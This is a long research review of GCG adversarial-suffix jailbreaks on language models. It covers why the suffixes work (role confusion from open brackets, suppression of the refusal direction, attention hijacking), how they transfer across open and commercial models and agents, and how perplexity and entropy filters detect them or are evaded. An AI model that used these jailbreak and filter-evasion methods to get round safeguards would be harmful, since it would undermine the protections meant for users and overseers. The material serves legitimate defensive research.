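Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used GCG for many purposes besides jailbreaking, mostly on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. In a harmless test, they chose a sequence of random numbers and searched for a string of 256 tokens that would make the model write that sequence. The model wrote it every time the string was in the prompt and never otherwise.

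The team recognised several tricks in the strings it examined. Some strings that made the model swear contained code-like instructions, with commands from programming or typesetting languages, such as a command to rewrite text, next to a version of the swearword. Another trick was switching languages mid-string. People had already used both tricks in hand-written jailbreaks, and the search rediscovered them just by lowering the loss.

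Another trick used a string that left a bracket open. The model began its reply by closing the bracket, then continued as if it were completing the user's text instead of answering it. This confusion about who was speaking could bypass safety training, which mostly covers how a model answers a user.

The code and the foreign words support the idea that the strings have content, since they mean roughly what the attacker wants. An open bracket is closer to pure disruption. Geiping and colleagues also found a string of only non-Latin characters that got the model to swear, apparently in large part by confusing the roles, and concluded that the other tricks were not necessary. Recognising a trick in a finished string is only suggestive, because a person can find patterns in almost any long string. Removing the bracket or the command and seeing the attack fail would be stronger evidence.

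More direct evidence for disruption comes from work on how models represent refusal. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Cakar and colleagues describe a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. It averages the states for harmful requests and for harmless ones and subtracts one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible states. To remove it from a state x, the researchers first scale r to a length of one, written r̂, and then calculate

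x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In a two-number example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). This removes the part of x along the refusal direction and leaves the rest unchanged. When Arditi and colleagues removed that direction throughout the model, it stopped refusing. When they added the direction to the states for harmless requests, the model refused them, including a request to list the benefits of yoga.

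If refusal depends on such a simple signal, a string could suppress it without meaning anything. In July 2026 Cakar and colleagues searched for suffixes that would weaken this signal, whereas GCG looks for suffixes that make the reply open agreeably. Their most effective version removed the usual refusal phrases from 91% of Llama 2's replies, but two classifiers rated only 9% and 1% of the replies as harmful. Both rates were far higher when the researchers removed the signal from the model directly. Perhaps a nonsense suffix weakens refusal but also makes it harder for the model to give a useful answer. The experiment shows that a suffix can act on the refusal signal, but not that ordinary GCG suffixes work this way.

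*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, the 2025 study of 1,200 suffixes, offers another account of disruption. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it calculates the next one. According to this account, the suffix takes over attention, so the tokens of the harmful request have less influence on how the reply begins. The strength of this effect would then matter more than the suffix's meaning.

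Universal suffixes fit both accounts. A suffix that weakens refusal in general should work with many requests, but so should one that contains a general instruction to comply, so universality doesn't show that a suffix is meaningless. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by replacing the tokens of a working suffix with related words, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did with their prompts. If the suffix contains an instruction, some of the replacements should still work, and those that do should be close in meaning.

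### How much is accident

The exact tokens in a string are probably largely accidental. Many tokens in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts had several substitutes that would have worked just as well, and the search happened to settle on one combination. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts are fragile, which also suggests that they closely fit one model's weights.

Fragility alone doesn't prove that a string is meaningless. A telephone number identifies a particular telephone, even though it stops working if one digit is wrong. If the prompts were pure accidents, it would also be hard to explain why they contain "wiki" when the target came from Wikipedia, or why changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" moves the answer to Canada. Melamed et al. and Duan et al. both report that many of their strings work on models that the search never used, which would be a strange coincidence unless the models share some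 of the features that the strings exploit.

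## Whether the prompts work on other, larger and newer models

If a suffix works on many models that the search never used, it is unlikely to exploit a quirk of just one model. Wide transfer would therefore be strong evidence against the sceptic's quirk premise.

Failure to transfer supports the sceptic less than it may seem to. Suppose GCG finds a working suffix for each of ten models, and none of the ten works on a second model. No suffix would be general, but the same procedure would have exposed the same kind of defect in all ten models, and each model would still have broken its own rule. Failure to transfer matters more for practical threat, because an attacker who lacks a model's weights has to make the suffix on another model and hope that it works on the target.

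### The commercial chatbots of 2023

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on two sizes of Vicuna at once, using 25 requests, and did this twice with different random choices. A third run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. These runs produced three suffixes, which they joined end to end to make a fourth. They tried all four on 388 new requests and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. Meade and colleagues describe the test behind these figures as a "brittle string-based metric".

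| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

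The bottom row counts an attack as successful if any of four attempts at a request worked. No single suffix worked on GPT-4 much more than a third of the time, and Claude 2 hardly ever complied. The test for PaLM 2 was more lenient than the others, because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and needed only one to comply. The longest suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the prompt and asked for clarification.

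Zou and colleagues suggested a reason for the high GPT-3.5 figures that partly supports the sceptic. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it partly imitates GPT-3.5 and may share its particular weaknesses. The team proposed building similar imitations of other commercial models to see whether suffixes would transfer better to those models. Suffixes made on LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies did transfer better than the team's other suffixes. But that result was an average over a set of target models, so it doesn't show that suffixes transfer especially well from an imitation to the original.

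A search can also go on too long. In the run on four models, success on the commercial chatbots rose during the first half and then began to fall. Apparently the search first found something that several models share, then fitted the suffix to those four models in particular.

### Open models with different safety training

In 2024 Meade and colleagues repeated this procedure with the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, making three suffixes for each. They judged replies with Llama Guard, a program that classifies text as harmful or harmless. They also tested the suffixes on open models developed with preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of several replies is better. Other chatbots in the study, including Vicuna, had learned to refuse only by imitating examples.

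The suffixes sometimes worked on two models without preference training, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. They did almost nothing on the preference-trained models, and the average gain in harmful replies was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Meade and colleagues then ran GCG directly on the preference-trained models, and those suffixes did not transfer consistently either. Some barely worked on the models they were optimised on, so they cannot be used to test transfer. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three optimised on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful replies from either. The searches ran for at most 24 hours, and Meade and colleagues say they have shown only that GCG does not reliably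 find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

One of their experiments supports the diagnostic value of suffixes even without transfer, because the suffix search exposed a large difference between two models that ordinary requests could hardly distinguish. They took the version of Llama 2 that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on replies from the safety-trained version. Across five sets of plainly worded harmful requests, only 0.2% of the imitation's replies were harmful, compared with none from the safety-trained version. But GCG broke the imitation within the first few rounds, while the safety-trained version was much harder to attack.

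Suffixes that work on a model also tend to work on that model with requests not used in the search. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 requests and found that, on models trained by imitation, they transferred to hate speech and controversial topics almost as well as to similar requests. Some suffixes work on far more requests than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* links this variation to how strongly a suffix takes over the model's attention, and supports the link with interventions. Using the finding to guide GCG made suffixes up to five times more universal in some cases, with no extra computation. Suppressing the effect inside the model at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of usefulness.

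### Which model receives the string

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, made strings on each of five open models with about 7 billion parameters and tried them on the other four. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used GCG to optimise one string to follow the request and another to precede it. They then tried each string in both positions and counted a success if GPT-4 judged that either attempt had worked.

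| Model under attack | Success of strings made on the other four models |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 52–73% |
| Mistral 7B | 31–59% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12–28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–1% |

The ranges barely overlap, so a transferred string's success depended much more on the model that received it than on the model it came from. This fits what Meade and colleagues found. It leaves open whether the strings exploit a shared weakness or a few models are just easy to disrupt.

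Judging by the Vicuna figures, the second possibility seems to be at least part of the answer. GCG optimised its strings to go at the end of a request, where they worked on Vicuna only 15 to 25% of the time. Trying them at the front as well added 36 to 49 percentage points. Perhaps almost any nonsense in front of a request makes Vicuna more likely to comply. Random strings in the same place would test this, but the comparison doesn't include any. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Vicuna answers about a quarter of harmful requests with no attack.

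Xiao and colleagues report much wider transfer from Llama 2. They made a single suffix on Llama-2-7B, repeated this three times, and tested the suffixes on 200 requests, using a classifier built for this kind of test to judge success. Ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 72% of requests with Qwen2, 79% with Mistral, 43% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with a Gemini 2.5 model (the paper calls it Flash in one place and Flash-Lite in another). The team's search over many short runs raised these rates to 86%, 93%, 81% and 57%. The rate for Gemma-7B stayed at 6 to 7%.

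The prompt included a plain instruction about how to begin the answer, which may explain why transfer was so much better than in the earlier tests. But both kinds of suffix used the same prompt, so the instruction can't explain the rise from 43% to 81% on GPT-3.5. That comparison is more informative than either rate, and it suggests that some past failures to transfer came from poor searches.

### A hundred chances at each request

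In 2024 Liao and Sun took a different approach and trained a generator, AmpleGCG, on successful GCG suffixes, so that it could write new ones for a given request without further search. Kumar and colleagues improved the generator that same year, and their version, AmpleGCG-Plus, needs fewer attempts.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) uses a much smaller generator that does not use the request. It learns to compress each suffix into a list of numbers and to reconstruct the suffix from them. After training, it turns random lists of numbers into new suffixes. The 1,686 GCG suffixes in the training set were made on small Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, none of which was a target, and about three quarters of the suffixes came from one model.

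The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests and counted a request as a success if an OpenAI safety classifier flagged any of the replies as breaking the rules. *SALSA* succeeded on 96% of requests with Llama-2-13B, 99% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with GPT-4o. The researchers also reran AmpleGCG-Plus with the same number of suffixes, and it succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-3.5 but only 1% with GPT-4o. Adding suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco to AmpleGCG-Plus's training raised its GPT-4o figure to 22%.

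These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. On Llama-2-13B, *SALSA*'s success rate fell from 96% with 100 suffixes to 73% with 25 and 5% with one. If each suffix independently had a 5% chance of working, at least one would work 72% of the time among 25 suffixes and 99% of the time among 100, which is close to the observed rates. By the same calculation, 45% on GPT-4o corresponds to a success rate of about 0.6% per suffix, if all requests are equally hard. The true average could be higher if a few requests are much easier than the rest.

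With rates this low, the judge's mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 would report a false success for 39% of requests after 100 attempts. Rajput and Subramanyam had four researchers rate a sample of apparent successes, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for harmfulness, but those replies came from Mistral-7B, not GPT-4o. Their GPT-4o comparison also has no figures for bare requests asked 100 times. This omission is serious because Nguyen and colleagues got Llama 2 to answer about half of their requests that way.

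The result is still evidence that suffixes do not depend entirely on the quirks of one model. AmpleGCG-Plus did far better on GPT-4o when it was trained on suffixes from more models, and *SALSA*, which drew on three model families, did better still. We would expect this if some patterns in the strings work on many models, though the two generators also differ in other ways.

### Larger models

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three open models, the largest of which was OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B. They tested ordinary harmful requests and requests for harmful code, and compared two ways of judging whether an attack had succeeded: searching the reply for refusal phrases and having GPT-4o assess it.

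| Requests and judging | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GPT-OSS, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, refusal phrases | 93.3% | 68.7% | no usable figure |
| Harmful requests, GPT-4o | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Coding requests, GPT-4o | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

Checking for refusal phrases did not work as a measure of success on the largest model, because its written-out reasoning rarely contains a stock refusal. By the stricter standard, success fell from 62.6% to 4.0% as the models got larger. Tan and colleagues attribute the fall to size, because optimising a prompt may be more complicated on a larger model.

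Three models are too few to establish that. They come from different companies with different safety training, and only GPT-OSS-20B is that large and also reasons before it answers. The search was also small, with 200 rounds of 100 trial suffixes each. That makes 20,000 in total, about a thirteenth of the number Zou and colleagues used. The 4% success rate shows that GCG can break a model of this size, but a longer search might succeed more often.

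*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of the effect of model size because it compares models within the same family. It covers ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, where success is easy to define, and GCG added ten tokens to each text.

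Without safety training, larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model about 50 times larger was fooled more often. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. The researchers also attacked safety-trained Qwen2.5 chatbots, using harmful requests that the models had refused, and GCG succeeded less often the larger the model was. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training, so size may help mainly by making that training more effective.

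### Training against the attack

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the attacked inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to its training data, and repeat. Howe and colleagues did this with GCG on classifiers. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

The protection also worked against a weaker attack that builds its string differently. It worked, mostly in larger models, when the researchers inserted the string shortly before the end of the text instead of at the end. It did not work reliably at any model size when the string was at the beginning. So the models had learned more than a list of bad strings, but had not learned to ignore nonsense wherever it appears. Eddoubi and colleagues' results make this limitation important, since moving a string to the front is easy.

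Howe and colleagues also compared the cost of attack and defence. For a given model, they found that the computing power A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grows with the amount D that the developer spends on adversarial training roughly as

A = c · Dˢ

where c depends on the model and s is less than 1. If s were 0.5, a developer who doubled D would force the attacker to spend only about 1.4 times as much. An attacker who also doubled their spending would come out ahead. This held for every size they studied, but larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models might eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from small classifiers to chatbots that are very different.

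Developers may already train newer chatbots to resist GCG. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) suggests this as one reason GCG did only about as well as the bare request in its tests on Gemma and Llama 3.1. It also reports that its version of GCG sometimes stopped early, which may have weakened the attack. A model that resists GCG with the usual target may still be vulnerable to suffixes optimised for other targets. Zhu and colleagues made GCG far more successful on Llama 3 just by choosing better openings for the target reply.

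### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. In one set-up, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers, while an attacker used that text to try to make it answer 42. More reasoning made attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

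Their list of attacks does not include GCG. The most similar attack uses soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that a researcher feeds into the model in place of words and adjusts by gradient. Soft tokens also have no readable meaning, and longer reasoning made them less effective when the researchers limited their size. But nobody can type a soft token into a chatbot, so this is only indirect evidence about GCG suffixes.

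The results were mixed for real misuse requests because the attacker, another language model, often found a wording that did not clearly break the rules, and extra reasoning can't resolve an ambiguous rule. An ordinary suffix attack leaves the harmful request in plain words, so there is less ambiguity. Zaremba and colleagues also note that the model must be able to tell instructions from data in its input, and that their work does not address this. An unreadable string could interfere with that ability, as the open-bracket trick did in Geiping and colleagues' experiments.

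*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attacked input resembles the model's training data, so already robust models gain most. If that is right, reasoning alone may do little against unreadable strings, which bear little resemblance to ordinary text, but may help a lot once adversarial training has made them familiar. Results for GPT-OSS-20B give a small hint that reasoning has limits. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was more vulnerable on coding requests because it reasons about whether an answer would be harmful, which is harder to judge for code.

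### The newest models, and the services around them

Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders can only test GCG on them by transfer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used transfer to test planted text on AI agents that read emails and files and can act on a user's behalf. GCG added unreadable tokens on both sides of a plainly worded instruction, such as one to send a certain email. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the action.

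GCG's prompts succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the small open model used in the search. The same prompts succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A search for readable attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and about 5% on GPT-5, but it could query GPT-5 directly, while GCG's prompts had to transfer from Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues attribute much of GCG's poor performance on the open models to its search being unstable with a practical amount of computation.

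These are good results for the newer models, but they concern prompt injection and strings from one small source model. All four commercial models also have newer successors. None of the experiments described so far gives a GCG success rate for the leading models of October 2026, or a white-box rate for any leading commercial model. *INFUSE* (2026), a new benchmark for planted text, includes GCG suffixes, but it makes them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It uses 200 rounds of 32 trial suffixes, or 6,400 in total, which is 2.5% of the number in the original experiments, so resisting them is a fairly easy test.

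A transfer test on a commercial chatbot, however thorough, measures the whole service, which may include hidden instructions and filters on inputs and outputs as well as the model. Meade and colleagues draw few conclusions from their GPT results for this reason, and because OpenAI may have blocked known suffixes without saying so. Zou and colleagues encountered this problem in 2023, when Claude's chat website seemed to screen messages before they reached the model, while the interface for programmers did not. The same model could therefore look more or less robust depending on how researchers accessed it.

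An attack on a service has to get past both the model and the filters, so when it fails, an outsider usually can't tell which of them stopped it. The filters may be all that a user of the service needs, but a failed attack doesn't show how the model would behave without them, for example in another company's product. Open models avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B without a company's service around it, so the 4.0% and 12.3% they measured describe the model itself. For a closed model, only the developer can measure this, by running a full search on the weights and reporting the success rate with the filters on and off.

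## Whether unreadable prompts are easy to detect

A company that runs a chatbot can inspect a prompt before the model answers it, and nonsense ought to be easy to spot. Sceptics argue that this makes unreadable prompts less of a practical threat. The strength of that argument depends on how often ordinary prompts also look like nonsense, and on whether attackers can disguise theirs as normal text.

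### Scoring a prompt

The usual test is perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard definition for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Each −log p is the loss on one token. GCG sums this loss over the opening of the reply, and a filter averages it over the prompt. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

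For example, a request of 30 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3 has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. Adding a suffix of 20 nonsense tokens with an average loss of 9 raises the total loss from 90 to 270. The average over all 50 tokens is then 5.4, which gives a perplexity of about 221. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass the request alone but block it with the suffix.

Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short burst of nonsense. If the same suffix follows 480 ordinary tokens, the average loss is only 3.24 and the perplexity about 26. Filters therefore also score short windows. Any ten tokens inside the suffix have a perplexity of about 8,100, however much ordinary text surrounds them. But this makes false alarms more likely on long, innocent prompts, because they contain many windows and one odd phrase is enough to set off the filter.

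### The filters of 2023

Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in a standard collection, without suffixes, so that none of these requests would trigger it. The filter missed at most 1% of GCG's attacks on each of five small open models when applied to whole prompts, and none when applied to ten-token windows.

Averaged over the five models, the filter on whole prompts also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16%. Jain and colleagues thought it would be untenable to reject one in ten innocent requests. They suggested handling flagged prompts in other ways, such as having another model paraphrase them, which tends to destroy a suffix but preserve a sensible request.

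Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to make 1,407 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The researchers set aside some prompts that still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts, and all the others scored above 200. But some of about 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

Many of those high-scoring ordinary prompts were very short, while an attack prompt contains a full request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas don't state a false-alarm rate, but their combined scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. The classifier caught none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

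### Ordinary text that looks improbable

People often type things that a language model cannot predict. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for short messages containing foreign words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns of false alarms on code, mathematics and web addresses, which are common in the emails an assistant might have to read. A table of sales figures can also cause false alarms, because the next number is hard to predict from the earlier ones.

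One typing error can push a short text's perplexity above a filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" as 137. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, above the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tested. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237. The paper meant the example as a warning to researchers who used perplexity to judge whether an altered text would arouse suspicion, but it applies equally to filters.

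The score also depends on the model that calculates it. A model trained almost entirely on English may score a question in Swahili as noise, while one trained on a lot of Swahili may score it as normal text. With a single threshold for all users, most false alarms would probably affect speakers of less common languages.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a low false-alarm rate can swamp a filter when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter catches and f the share of innocent prompts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is then

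dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. In a million prompts, the filter would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 prompts. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged prompts, or 0.9%, would be attacks. With the 6.3% false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured, that share would be below 0.2% even if the filter caught every attack.

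For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent prompt in 11,000. The classifier that also used length may have been that accurate on its own test set, but it raised only one false alarm there, which is too few to estimate a rate from. The ordinary prompts also came from existing collections rather than a service's live traffic.

The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) cites logs in which 3 to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. If 4% of prompts were attacks, nearly 80% of the alarms in the example would be real. But most toxic prompts are probably rude or improper requests with no optimised string.

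How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Few companies would turn away 9,999 innocent users to stop 90 attacks. Sending the 10,089 flagged prompts to a slower, more thorough check is much more reasonable, since they make up only 1% of the traffic. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would still flag 81 of the attacks, along with about 100 innocent prompts.

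### Optimised text that reads normally

An attacker who knows about the filter can make GCG optimise for low perplexity too, as Jain and colleagues did in 2023 to test their own defence. GCG did poorly at optimising for both aims. When they gave low perplexity enough weight for almost all the prompts to pass the whole-prompt filter, only 20% passed the windowed filter, and the success rate was about the same as with no attack.

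Shorter strings did better. With ten tokens instead of 20, the attack succeeded 52% of the time and passed the ten-token windowed filter 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues report these rates separately, so the share of prompts that both succeeded and passed the filter could be anywhere from 0% to 32%.

They attributed the difficulty to the weakness of existing text searches and left open whether better searches would overcome it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) suggests that better searches have overcome it. Its optimised suffixes, which it describes as needing little compute, had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. A filter on whole prompts stopped GCG's suffixes but missed these. A filter that scored only the end of the prompt might catch more of them, but the paper did not test one.

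Howe and colleagues had similar trouble with BEAST, a search that builds its string one token at a time. After the attack, average perplexity rose in only nine of 21 texts, and the highest perplexity of any part rose in only two. Perplexity also varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many errors. They concluded that perplexity filtering might help alongside other defences but was not practical by itself.

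It is harder to say what an attacker gives up by making prompts fluent. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on three open models, with 100 harmful requests each, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Besides GCG, the attacks included AutoDAN, which creates new prompts from the most successful earlier ones, and JSAA, which makes random changes to a suffix.

| Attack success | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
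|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no filter | 28% | 7% | 71% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| AutoDAN, with or without the filter | 61% | 29% | 49% |
| JSAA, with or without the filter | 94% | 85% | 77% |

The filter removed most of GCG's successes but none of those from the other two attacks. Without the filter, AutoDAN still beat GCG on two of the three models, so an attacker on those two models would have lost nothing by choosing AutoDAN, which the filter did not stop.

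The attacks differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much requiring fluency weakens an attack. Passing the filter also doesn't prove that a prompt is readable, since a long, ordinary passage around a garbled suffix would lower the average perplexity. Jain and colleagues isolated the effect of fluency better by running the same search with and without the fluency requirement, and they found that the requirement severely weakened the attack. Most likely, requiring fluency greatly weakened GCG as it stood in 2023 but weakens searches designed for fluency much less.

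### A common budget for comparing attacks

Success rates do not show which of two attacks is better if one may use any string and the other has to pass a filter. Boreiko and colleagues observe that many attacks are already designed to keep perplexity low, which has made low perplexity an unofficial rule. They object to measuring perplexity with a language model, because scores from different models are not comparable and it is hard to tell why a text got its score.

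They use an N-gram model instead, which is essentially a table of counts. In its simplest form it looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens, and ignoring some corrections for rare pairs, it estimates the probability that b follows a as

p(b | a) = (number of times ab occurs) / (number of times a occurs)

If "peanut" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "butter" follows it 400 times, the probability of "butter" after "peanut" is 0.4. If a closing bracket never follows "peanut", that pair counts as extremely improbable. Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs in about a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to calculate perplexity with the standard formula. A prompt's perplexity is therefore the same whichever chatbot is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair made a prompt fail the perplexity test.

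In this threat model, an attack must stay below a perplexity limit that nearly all ordinary prompts meet, and the researchers also count the computation it uses. They adapted well-known attacks to the limit and ran them against several safety-trained models. The attacks succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported, but those that search through tokens still clearly outperformed those in which another language model writes a persuasive prompt. Because every attack had to meet the limit, the token-search attacks' lead cannot come simply from a freedom to use arbitrarily improbable strings.

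The most successful attack, a random search called PRS, also wraps the request in a fixed, human-written template, so the search alone does not explain its success. The successful attacks relied heavily on pairs of tokens that are rare or absent in ordinary text, including some typical of program code or Reddit.

A prompt can meet the limit and still be unreadable. In "the end of the day care package holiday season", every pair of neighbouring words is common, but the whole makes no sense, and a table of pairs cannot detect that. The limit therefore holds attacks to the same standard without restoring the old requirement that a person should find the text natural.

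### Watching for a change partway through

A suffix attack begins with an ordinary request and then becomes unreadable. Several detectors look for this change. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, for instance, evaluates each token by its perplexity and context instead of giving the whole prompt a single score.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues, in work published in May 2026, track the model's uncertainty as it reads. Before each token the model has a probability for every token v that could come next, and the entropy of these probabilities is

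H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy measures how open the choice of next token is before the token appears, unlike loss, which measures how surprising the actual token was. If two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.7. With 20 equally likely tokens, it is about 3. An attacker who wants fluent text has more tokens to choose from where many continuations are plausible.

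The detector works in four steps:

1. It records the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every conversation, and takes the median as the normal level.
2. For each token of the user's message, it calculates how far the entropy lies above or below that level. It divides the result by the typical spread to get a standardised value Z.
3. It keeps a running total, W = max(0, previous W + Z), so the total can never fall below zero.
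4. It raises an alarm when W passes a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 8. Values of Z that alternate between +1 and −1 never take the total above 1. One token at +4 raises it to 4, and negative values after it bring the total back down. Twenty tokens at +0.5 each bring it to 10 and set off the alarm, although no single token is unusual.

The test was deliberately hard. It used 1,012 attack prompts, 200 from GCG and the rest from four newer search methods, most of them designed to produce fluent text. It also used 1,012 ordinary prompts, including questions in many languages, which the researchers chose to have about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks.

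They report two measures, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and R is the share of attacks that are flagged.

| Detector, on Llama-2-7B | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46 | not given |
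| Best windowed perplexity | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Running total of entropy | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Running total of token loss | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Whole-prompt perplexity could not separate the two groups because the researchers had matched them on it. Surprisingly, the last row shows that the running total worked even better with token loss, which perplexity averages, than with entropy. Most of the improvement therefore came from accumulating small deviations, and entropy was not essential. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. On five other models, the entropy detector's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 and always matched or exceeded that of the best windowed filter.

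So even fluent optimised suffixes often leave a statistical trace, but a detector with an F1 of 0.82 is still far too inaccurate to block prompts automatically. In a test on Llama-2-7B where half of all prompts were attacks, about 80% of the prompts the detector flagged were attacks. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught roughly 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 22% of the ordinary prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rate would produce more than 200,000 false alarms per million prompts. Real traffic would include easier cases than the test did, but the false-alarm rate would still have to fall enormously for automatic blocking to be usable.

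Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a more modest role for the detector, which is to screen prompts first and decide which ones to send to a guard model, a safety classifier such as Llama Guard. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to one version of Llama Guard and 34% of those to another, with practically no loss in F1. Whenever the detector flagged an attack on Llama-2-7B, it did so at a point inside the suffix, so an operator could in principle remove the suffix and answer the rest of the prompt.

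The main experiments do not test the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it, and the researchers acknowledge that someone might optimise suffixes to keep the entropy steady. They also leave strings placed before the request, and text planted by third parties, to future work. The lack of tests with the string before the request matters because moving it there was enough to defeat some models' training against GCG.

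### What a filter leaves in place

A perplexity filter blocks unreadable prompts but does not fix the defect they exploit. The model's weights are unchanged, so it would still answer the same nonsense prompts if someone ran it without the filter. Fluent optimised prompts and hand-written jailbreaks still get past the filter. They may exploit different weaknesses from the one that GCG exploits, but they show that the model can still be made to break its rule.

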